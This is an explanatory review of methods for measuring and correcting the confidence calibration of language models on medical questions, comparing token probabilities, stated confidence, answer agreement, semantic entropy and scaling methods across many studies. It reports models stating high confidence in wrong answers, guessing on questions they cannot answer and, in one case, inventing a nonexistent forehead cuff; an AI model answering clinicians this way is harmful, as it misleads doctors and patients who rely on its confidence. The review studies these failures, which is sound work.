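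When a closed model hides its probabilities, Li and colleagues run two open models over the text it wrote and count the places where the two disagree. Combining this count with DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence cut the model's average calibration error on mathematics from 32–40% to 14–16%. The method requires running two extra models and using a small set of test problems to choose the threshold for what counts as a disagreement.

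#### Reading a token probability as the chance of disease

Gao and colleagues took disease probabilities from the tokens "A" for yes and "B" for no, and got about 0.33 for each of the 660 patients. These probabilities looked well calibrated for sepsis but not for the rarer diseases. The calibration error was 0.18 to 0.21 for arrhythmia, which 16% of the patients had, and 0.21 to 0.25 for heart failure, which 11% had.

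A token probability is the model's estimate of how likely a token, such as the letter A, is to come next in a text. If A is the answer option for sepsis, nothing in ordinary training ties its probability to the share of patients with the same blood results who have sepsis. The probability can depend on the order of the options or the wording of the question, neither of which changes whether the patient has sepsis.

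Asking the same models to state the chance of disease as a percentage worked no better, with an average AUROC of 0.51. Yet the LLM in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* estimated probabilities with less error than clinicians in all five test cases, both before testing and after a negative result. That study used short written cases like those in teaching material, whereas Gao and colleagues supplied a list of vital signs and laboratory values. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

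### Asking the model for a number

The simplest prompt is "Rate your confidence from 0 to 100." It works with any chatbot, but the model generates the number the same way it generates other text. It may write "90" largely because people who answer questions tend to write numbers like 90. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest this imitation as one reason for the high scores they saw.

Their study of 2,522 licensing exam questions is the clearest comparison of stated confidence with token probabilities. Token probability had the higher AUROC for all nine models, including these five:

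| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The token probabilities were much more useful for ranking answers than as literal values. For GPT-4o, the best cutoff rounded to 100%. Answers above it were right 98% of the time and answers below it 66% of the time, so an answer with a probability of 99% could fall in the less accurate group. The researchers chose the cutoff on the same questions they used to test it, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is. Token probabilities also worked less well in a language that the smaller models handled poorly. Phi-3-Mini's AUROC fell to 0.56 on the licensing exam from mainland China.

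Several variants are designed to produce a better score. In two-step elicitation, the user sends the question and the finished answer back to the model and asks for a score. In P(True), the user shows the model its answer beside some alternatives and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "True", so this method combines asking the model to judge its answer with reading its token probabilities.

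Newer models state more useful confidence scores, but not consistently. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society's website. The confidence stated in the first reply had an AUROC of 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four. Averaging the stated confidence over repeated replies lowered the AUROC to 0.66 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for Claude, but raised it to 0.66 for Gemini. Han and colleagues suspect the first reply's apparent advantage was partly luck.

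### Agreement among repeated answers

An LLM usually draws its tokens at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token and gives nearly identical answers, and at 1, it draws from its unadjusted probabilities. To measure agreement, a program submits the question perhaps ten times at a temperature well above 0. The confidence score is the share of replies that give the most common answer, so it is 0.7 if seven of ten agree.

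Asking a model the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agree requires only text output, so it works on closed models. This method has done well in medical tests, including a comparison that Testoni and Calixto set out to extend. In that comparison, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave free-text answers to 723 questions about diagnosis and treatment: 418 from licensing exams, 200 from published case reports and 105 that the researchers wrote. Physicians graded the answers. Each model answered every question 15 times, and GPT-4 counted how many replies matched the most common one. That count predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74.

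A second version replaced GPT-4's count with a numerical measure of how similar the replies were. Its AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.68 to 0.79, but it was badly calibrated because nearly all its scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0 whether or not the answer was right. The scores would need to be corrected using cases with known answers before a doctor could read them as probabilities.

Stated confidence, not agreement, did best for Llama 3 on diagnosis, and token probabilities did best for Llama 2 on treatment. Most scores worked better for diagnosis than for treatment. For GPT-4, the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.79 on diagnosis and 0.71 on treatment. A likely reason is that treatment questions often have several partly acceptable answers, so replies can differ without any being clearly wrong.

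### Semantic entropy

Counting identical replies fails with free text, because a model can put one recommendation in many ways. Semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings instead of wordings. A program

1. samples several answers to the same question,
2. groups the answers that mean the same, and
3. computes the entropy of the groups.

In the second step, Farquhar and colleagues group two answers together only if each entails the other, as "He can stay on metformin" and "There is no need to stop metformin" do. Either an LLM or a smaller model built for the task can check for entailment.

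If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose a model answers ten times whether a man with an eGFR of 53 should stop taking metformin:

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same dose | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| Stop | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Halve the dose | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit used when entropy is calculated with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. A split of seven and three gives 0.61. The most common answer still has a 70% share, but the entropy is lower because the other three answers agree with each other.

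This version needs only the text of the answers. The original version also weights each answer by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well.

Entropy has to be converted to a scale from 0 to 1 before it can be read as confidence, so an entropy of 0.80 doesn't mean 80% confidence or 80% doubt. The resulting score depends on the formula. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, divides the entropy by its maximum for the number of answers sampled, which here gives an uncertainty of 0.35, or a confidence of 0.65. Han and colleagues divide by the maximum for the number of answer options, which was five in their cases, and this would give the same ten answers a confidence of 0.50. Using the share of the most common answer as the score gives 0.70. These scores can be equally good at ranking answers, but at most one of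 them can be calibrated.

#### How well it detects errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their medical example, a model asked repeatedly which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one set on the life sciences, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. P(True) averaged 0.70, and entropy computed over exact wordings was within 0.01 of that. The models tested were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old.

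The grouping step can go wrong. In one case, the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. The same could happen in medicine if a model sometimes replies "continue metformin" and sometimes adds "and check the eGFR every year", because the longer reply entails the shorter one but not the reverse. For whole paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the answers to those questions.

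A model that makes the same error every time gets a high agreement score for a wrong answer. This may be why *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports overconfident agreement scores even for strong models such as o1.

#### A test in radiology

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system could become more accurate by refusing questions with high entropy. GPT-4o answered 706 questions about medical images 15 times each. It was right on 51.7% of all questions and 76.3% of the 334 that remained after the strictest filter.

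Much of that gain came from refusing the hardest kinds of question. One of the two datasets had 125 questions each on scan type, imaging plane, organ and abnormality. The filter kept 114 of the questions about scan type, on which GPT-4o was already 82% accurate, but only 11 about abnormalities, on which it was 14% accurate. Accuracy on this dataset rose from 59% to 79%. If the filter had kept the same number from each category but picked them at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 73%, which is roughly two-thirds of the improvement. Refusing hard questions is useful, but a radiologist probably needs more help with abnormalities than with recognising a CT scan. On the other dataset, the filter kept only 29 of 206 clinical cases, and GPT-4o got about half of those right.

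The cutoff was 0.3, with entropy calculated using base-10 logarithms. Using the same number with natural logarithms would make the filter more than twice as strict, because every entropy value would be larger. The metformin example, for instance, would score 0.80 instead of 0.35. Even in base 10, the cutoff allows considerable disagreement. If 15 answers split nine to six between two diagnoses, the entropy is 0.29 and the question passes.

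#### What it costs

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. When most answers agree, comparing each new answer only with the groups found so far avoids many of these comparisons. The paper proposes a Bayesian estimate, which needs fewer samples because it starts from a prior belief about how the meanings are distributed.

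Generating the answers can still take a long time. In Han and colleagues' study, GPT-5 needed an average of 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens to answer a case once. Twenty answers took 29 minutes and about 128,000 tokens. Ten answers seemed to be enough for stable results, which would halve both the time and the tokens. Sending the requests at the same time would also shorten the wait, but it would not reduce the cost.

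### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Han and colleagues also tested a hybrid. For each option, they multiplied its share of the 20 replies by the average confidence the model stated when choosing it, and took the highest result as the confidence score. If a model picks A 12 times with an average confidence of 80% and B eight times with 90%, the result is 48% for A (60% × 80%) and 36% for B (40% × 90%), so the score is 48%.

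| Model | First stated confidence | Share of the most common answer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

These differences in AUROC are small for a study of 94 cases. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's hybrid score runs from 0.73 to 0.92, which includes the 0.79 for agreement alone. The researchers also devised the hybrid after seeing the data, so it needs a test on new cases.

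The hybrid score was better calibrated than the share of the most common answer for all four models. For GPT-5, the ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.10. Part of the improvement arises because multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a result lower than either. The hybrid therefore lowers any model's confidence, which helped these overconfident models but would worsen the calibration of an underconfident one.

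### Classifiers trained on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A researcher can record these activations for questions with known answers and train a small classifier to predict from them whether the model's answer is right. Once trained, the classifier needs only one answer from the model, but it also needs the activations, which in practice requires a model with downloadable weights.

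Such a classifier is trained on particular questions and may not work well on others. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, it had an average AUROC of 0.69 and did worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets. A hospital would face the same problem if it trained a classifier on exam questions and used it on questions from its wards.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains the classifier to predict semantic entropy rather than correctness. It computes the entropy from repeated answers to each training question, and the classifier learns to estimate it from the activations. Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong, and a new question needs no repeated sampling, as *SEReDeEP* (2025) notes. But the classifier can at best reproduce semantic entropy, including its mistakes.

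Gao and colleagues trained a conventional classifier to predict disease from the language model's last-layer activations, using the same 660 patients. Of the methods they tested, this came closest to the performance of a classifier trained directly on the patients' records, and nearly matched it for sepsis. The simpler explanation is that the activations still contained the blood results from the prompt, and the new classifier learned to use them. The result could also mean that the activations encoded who was ill, but the model's answers didn't reflect it. The researchers didn't find the result surprising, because both methods train a classifier on patients with known diagnoses.

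### Features of the written reasoning

Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Testoni and Calixto tested whether its surface features could serve as a confidence score. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning. They then fitted a simple regression to predict correctness from these counts, using 40% of the questions the model answered, and tested it on the other 60%.

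With two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, this method came close to semantic entropy in calibration and discrimination while needing one answer instead of ten. The calibration comparison slightly favours the new method, because its regression was fitted using labels of which answers were right, whereas semantic entropy used no such labels.

Both models made more errors when their reasoning was longer. More uses of the word "wait" lowered the predicted accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-70B but raised it for s1.1-32B. A hospital therefore couldn't apply one model's formula to another, and it might have to refit the formula after a model update. The method also fails if a provider shows only a summary of the reasoning.

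### The best choice changes with the specialty

Testoni and Calixto ran the broadest of these medical comparisons, testing ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties and of six types, such as diagnosis and treatment. Semantic entropy from ten answers per question did best overall, and most single-answer methods did poorly on both calibration and discrimination. Because the questions were multiple choice, the researchers could group answers by the chosen option without judging whether two texts meant the same thing. When they repeated the test at a temperature of 1, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.67 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B.

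Older results were much worse. Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, tested two small Llama 2 models on three sets of biomedical questions and found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.53. Their own method reached only 0.59. It had the model explain its answer, write a question about each step of the explanation, and answer each question twice, once with the explanation in view and once without. The uncertainty score was the share of steps on which the two answers conflicted.

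Better models probably explain part of the improvement since then, but not all of it. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model in Testoni and Calixto's study, got only 42% of the questions right in the repeat, yet its AUROC was 0.87. One possible reason is that the researchers shuffled the options before every answer. A model that guesses "B" whenever it doesn't know the answer will choose different treatments across answers, which produces high entropy.

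The study compared models within each specialty using semantic entropy alone, and no model was best in every specialty. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate, at 89%, but Llama-3.1-70B, at 85%, was better calibrated. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra medical training, did well in biomedical engineering and less well in cardiology and infectious diseases. On questions about procedures, it had the highest accuracy of all ten models but the worst calibration and discrimination. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, were accurate and well calibrated but surprisingly poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. That could happen if they gave the same answer each time a question was repeated, since the entropy would then be zero for both right and wrong answers.

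The best method may also change. In the five less common specialties, the features of the written reasoning remained effective for DeepSeek-R1-70B but brought little improvement for s1.1-32B.

The exact rankings are uncertain because each of the six common specialties had only 145 questions. A model with 85% accuracy made about 22 errors in each, and its AUROC depends heavily on those few errors. In speech and language pathology, all ten models scored between 27% and 35%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, although most scored above 75% in occupational therapy. The gap is large enough that the speech and language pathology questions and answer key are worth checking before anyone draws conclusions about the models' confidence in that field.

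## How well calibrated are current models on medical questions?

On multiple-choice medical exams, leading models' stated confidence is now within about 6 to 13 percentage points of their accuracy. On questions about medical images, the gap is often 20 points or more. Calibration may be improving as models become more capable, in which case the problem will mostly go away as models advance. Or it may be improving on exams but lagging elsewhere, including on much of what doctors need help with.

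### Six models on 2,000 exam questions

In June 2026, Boie and colleagues published the best comparison of recent models on exam questions. They drew 100 random questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and gave all 2,000 to six models. They used two-step elicitation to get a confidence score from 0 to 100, and averaged each model's ECE over the 20 specialties.

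The last column of this table was added to their figures. It gives the ECE each model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence every time, which equals its error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
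| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's expected calibration error (ECE) was nearly 50% lower than it would have been if the model had reported 100% confidence in every answer. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, but it would have had almost exactly the same ECE if it had reported 100% every time. GPT-5's ECE was close to Claude's partly because GPT-5 made fewer mistakes.

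Claude's lead over GPT-5 is too small to be meaningful, because each model's ECE varied much more than that across specialties (standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.030). The gap between either model and GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance.

These results give some support to the idea that more capable models are better calibrated. GPT-5's ECE is half that of the older GPT-4o, and the largest model in the GPT-5 family was the best calibrated. But GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano were equally well calibrated despite a four-point difference in accuracy, and Gemini doesn't fit the pattern at all.

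Some of the improvement also comes from higher accuracy alone. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that is right 97% of the time can be overconfident by at most three points on average. A model's ECE can therefore fall as its accuracy rises, even if its confidence scores are no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Boie and colleagues caution that models may use the 0–100 scale differently, so some of the differences between them may come from how they express confidence. The prompt may also have added some error, because the rating was labelled the answer's "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant "definitely certain". If a model took "uncertainty" literally and scored 2% of its answers near zero because it was sure of them, its ECE could rise by almost 0.02.

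### What 100 questions per specialty can show

Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Accuracy was also highest for skin and lowest for preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues describe the range in ECE as a threefold difference between specialties, but chance could account for much of it.

Averaging over six models removes only part of the chance error, because all six answered the same questions and an unusually hard batch would worsen all their scores. If chance shifts each specialty's average ECE by about 0.02, the best and worst of the 20 specialties would typically differ by about 0.07 even if the models were equally well calibrated on all of them. The observed difference was 0.10.

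The result for preventive medicine is probably at least partly real, because the models were overconfident there across the range of confidence scores. But 100 questions are too few to rank the specialties in between or to give a reliable ECE for one model in one specialty, so a hospital couldn't use these figures to choose a model for its cardiology ward.

It isn't clear why preventive medicine came last. Boie and colleagues suggest that its questions may have more ambiguous answers, but they didn't control for difficulty or question style. Another possible reason is that parts of the answer key are out of date, since preventive medicine includes vaccination schedules and national health programmes, which change. Rechecking those 100 answers would be an easy way to find out.

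### Older models were nearly as confident when they were wrong

Tests of an earlier generation gave a bleaker picture. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, took 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in five specialties and had GPT-4 rephrase each one twice, which made 1,965. Twelve models answered them and divided 100% of confidence among the four options. On average, they gave their chosen answer 76.1% when it was right and 74.4% when it was wrong. Six of the twelve show the range:

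| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Omar and colleagues report that GPT-4o had the largest gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers, at 5.4 points, although their table lists 5.9 for Llama-3-70B. Both gaps are small compared with the spread of the scores. If GPT-4o's scores were roughly bell-shaped, the reported averages and standard deviations would imply an AUROC of about 0.60. Bentegeac and colleagues measured 0.70 for the same model's stated confidence on US exam questions, so the AUROC may depend on the questions and the prompt.

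The study partly supports the optimistic reading, since the six least accurate models were overconfident by about 26 points on average and the six most accurate by only about two. But the two-point average includes large errors that partly cancel out, because GPT-4 was 18 points overconfident and GPT-4o was 11 points underconfident. The prompt may explain some of GPT-4o's underconfidence. A model that has to divide 100% among four options may assign some to each of the three it didn't choose, which it wouldn't need to do if it rated only its chosen answer.

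Different prompts also make it hard to measure progress by comparing this study with Boie and colleagues'. Still, average confidence seems to have moved closer to accuracy. It is less certain whether newer models are better at identifying their own mistakes, because Boie and colleagues' main results don't include AUROC. Han and colleagues' ultrasound cases suggest that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are better at this, but that Gemini 3 Pro is not.

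### Questions that punish familiar answers

Exam questions reward models for recognising familiar patterns. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes 100 questions that each suggest a familiar answer but include a detail that rules it out. In one, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which in most exam questions would point to a brain bleed, but a brain bleed is impossible because this patient has no brain. In another, about taking blood pressure in an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 proposed using a special forehead cuff, which does not exist.

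Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best models, now about two years old, scored lower, with DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. The researchers measured each model's confidence by how often its answers agreed across 15 runs. All four models were overconfident, and smaller models were more so.

The same models had much better accuracy and Brier scores on 254 clinical questions from a standard benchmark. This is the most direct evidence that calibration on exams doesn't carry over to other questions, because the models and the measure of confidence were the same and only the questions differed.

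This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Brier scores partly reflect accuracy, so they would probably have been worse on the harder questions even if calibration had stayed the same. The reliability diagrams avoid that problem, but both measures have another. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, and changed only the patient's age between runs, by up to ten days. High agreement between runs may therefore partly reflect the low temperature.

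On 20 of the questions, most of the physicians answered incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of these and consistently wrong on eight, where it chose the correct option in at most four of 15 runs. The researchers argue that flawed questions would have produced scattered answers, so this consistency suggests the questions are sound. The answer key could still contain mistakes, in which case a model that consistently gave the correct answer would be marked consistently wrong. But the researchers also inspected the eight questions by hand and found no systematic flaw.

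The paper acknowledges that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases. The test shows that a model can be consistently wrong on questions that require only basic medical knowledge, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

### Medical images

Larger studies with less contrived image questions found similar results. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (visual question answering), Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on three sets of questions about radiology images. They measured confidence as the level of agreement among 20 answers and used an LLM to judge whether answers were correct. The number in each model's name gives its size in billions of weights.

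| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 |

Larger models weren't reliably better calibrated. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, accuracy and confidence both rose by about nine points, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Byun and colleagues compared smaller and larger models of the same family on different types of questions, and the larger model was better calibrated in eight of the 15 comparisons and worse in seven. Telling the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help either. The gap was wider when a model had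 to write its own answer than when the question offered fixed choices such as yes or no, which suggests that multiple-choice tests understate the problem.

This is good evidence that size alone does not make a model well calibrated. It is weaker evidence that calibration has not improved from one generation to the next, because even the largest of these models is far less capable than the leading commercial ones.

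*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study that tested 12 models and eight ways of measuring uncertainty. Its 1,680 multiple-choice questions covered eight kinds of image, including CT scans, microscope slides and close-ups of skin. The models answered between 34% and 47% of the questions correctly.

The one commercial model, GPT-4.1-Mini, was 43% accurate and had an ECE between 0.39 and 0.43 under all eight methods. Two versions of MedGemma, which has extra medical training, were the worst calibrated overall. In the Qwen2.5 family, the model with 72 billion weights was better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right than the one with 7 billion, with a best AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.64. Its estimates of that likelihood were slightly less accurate, with a lowest ECE of 0.20 compared with 0.17.

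Across image types, the quality of the uncertainty scores depended mainly on the model's accuracy. Both calibration and discrimination were worst where the model made the most mistakes. This suggests the two readings are compatible. Calibration may improve on each task as models master it, so any fixed test will show progress over the years. But there will always be tasks that models haven't mastered, where their confidence is least reliable, and doctors are probably most likely to want a second opinion on those cases.

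Fazla and colleagues also replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply, while uncertainty barely changed. Uncertainty on the original questions was still somewhat informative, because models were more likely to abandon their answers when it had been high.

There is less evidence on how well calibrated large commercial models are on images. GPT-5's agreement scores on Han and colleagues' ultrasound cases had an ECE more than three times that of its stated confidence on MedMCQA, but the different method and the small sample probably explain some of that gap.

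### Differential diagnosis

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. For a breathless patient, it might include pneumonia, heart failure and a clot in the lung. Doctors usually record their uncertainty this way before the test results are in, so a model that leaves out a serious possibility is in effect overconfident in the conditions it does list.

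*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case moved in stages from differential diagnosis through testing and final diagnosis to treatment, and the models could still see the earlier stages. Medical students marked the 16,254 responses. Most models did best on the final diagnosis. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, all the models got it right more than 90% of the time when they had the full information. Failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

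The 80% failure rate reflects a strict scoring rule, under which a response failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question lists ten conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will fail about 80% of such questions (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). In the paper's regression, accuracy on differentials was only about 21 points below accuracy on final diagnoses, which suggests that many of the failed answers were mostly right.

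Rao and colleagues conclude that the models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The failure rates alone don't establish this, because a list fails whether it has one condition too many or one too few. The study also didn't collect confidence scores, so it can't show whether a model was more confident in its complete lists than in its incomplete ones. It supports the pessimistic reading indirectly, because accuracy is lowest at the stage where uncertainty is highest.

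Newer models generally did better. Models optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76 on a combined score for all the stages, where 1 is perfect, and the others averaged 0.67. But even the newer models remained weak at differential diagnosis. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search, so the results may understate what some of these models can do. But the cases are public and may have been in the models' training text, which would inflate their scores.

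In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Marc Succi, the study's corresponding author, says he believes better training, benchmarks and system design can fix overconfidence. He also warns against assuming that better final answers mean better clinical reasoning.

### The newest models

Nobody appears to have published a medical calibration study of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Developers publish health evaluations, but these don't measure calibration.

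OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the version before GPT-6.2 Astra. It reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' requests, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI published this Astra score on 22 September, after finding that it had misconfigured the first run.

The scores come from physician-written rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence among the company's aims in health. A rubric can reward a well-placed hedge in a single answer, but that doesn't measure calibration. The scoring may also discourage some hedges. HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for each 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so adding a 250-character caveat to a long answer lowers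 the score by about 0.7 points unless the rubric awards at least that much for the caveat.

The system card also reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. Those conversations aren't specifically medical, and a model that makes fewer errors may still be just as confident in the ones it makes. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticized the card for not giving the number of items in its internal hallucination benchmark.

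Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) highlights improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Fable 5.2 also has safeguards against the misuse of biology, and such safeguards can complicate medical testing. When Anthropic launched the earlier Claude Fable 5, a safety filter sent flagged requests to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar et al., 2026) examines how this affected ordinary health questions. Anyone measuring the calibration of a model with such a filter needs to know which model wrote each answer, because the result will otherwise combine answers from both models.

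General tests give a hint of what a medical study might find. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a non-medical test of how often models guess when they don't know the answer to a factual question. In November 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In late October the figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All of these models are highly capable, so capability doesn't easily explain such large differences. They probably depend more on what each developer rewarded in training, in which case greater capability alone won't eliminate overconfidence.

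## Can poor calibration be corrected, and can an error rate be guaranteed?

A hospital that has enough questions with known answers can remove much of a model's overconfidence without retraining the model. It can also have the model return a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Both methods use a sample of past cases, called the calibration set, and can fail when new cases no longer resemble that sample.

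### Temperature scaling

Before a model assigns probabilities to the options of a multiple-choice question, it computes a raw score z for each one. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before converting the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the four options have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0:

| Option | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
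|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 83% | 58% |
| B | 2 | 11% | 21% |
| C | 1 | 4% | 13% |
| D | 0 | 2% | 8% |

A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and one below 1 concentrates them. The evaluator picks the temperature T that minimises the average negative log probability of the right answer across the calibration set.

Dividing the scores by a positive number never changes the order of the options within a question, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. It can change how questions rank by confidence, though, so AUROC can change slightly. For example, when T goes from 1 to 2, an option that leads one serious rival by 1 point falls from 73% to 62%, while an option that leads three equal rivals by 2.5 points falls from 80% to 54%.

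*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested the method on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and the Arabic-focused Jais-adapted-7B, using 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions. Mariya repeatedly fitted the temperature on a random half of the questions and measured calibration on the other half. To calculate AUROC, Mariya scored each answer by the gap between the model's top two options.

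| Model and language | Accuracy | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 8.7 | 0.386 | 0.068 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 10.9 | 0.486 | 0.035 | 0.65 |
| Jais, English | 37% | 3.4 | 0.242 | 0.042 | 0.60 |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 5.7 | 0.309 | 0.042 | 0.58 |

Scaling with a single temperature removed between 82% and 93% of the calibration error. Qwen needed a high temperature because it had assigned its answer a probability above 99% on 69% of the English questions, and only 66% of those answers were right. The study can't show whether Arabic itself makes calibration harder, because the two exams cover different subjects at different levels.

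The low calibration error after scaling is less useful than it looks, especially for Jais. In one test split, 98% of its confidence scores on Arabic questions fell into two bins averaging 27% and 33%, close to its overall accuracy of 31%. These scores are well calibrated but barely help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A single temperature also can't correct every part of the confidence range. Qwen's most confident English answers averaged 83% confidence after scaling, but 92% of them were right.

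### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling needs the score of every option, which many providers hide. Platt scaling needs only one confidence score s per answer, so it also works on a number the model states in words. It fits two constants, a and b, to the calibration set:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a smooth curve and requires only that the corrected confidence never fall as the original confidence rises. It can correct more irregular patterns of miscalibration but generally needs more data to do so reliably.

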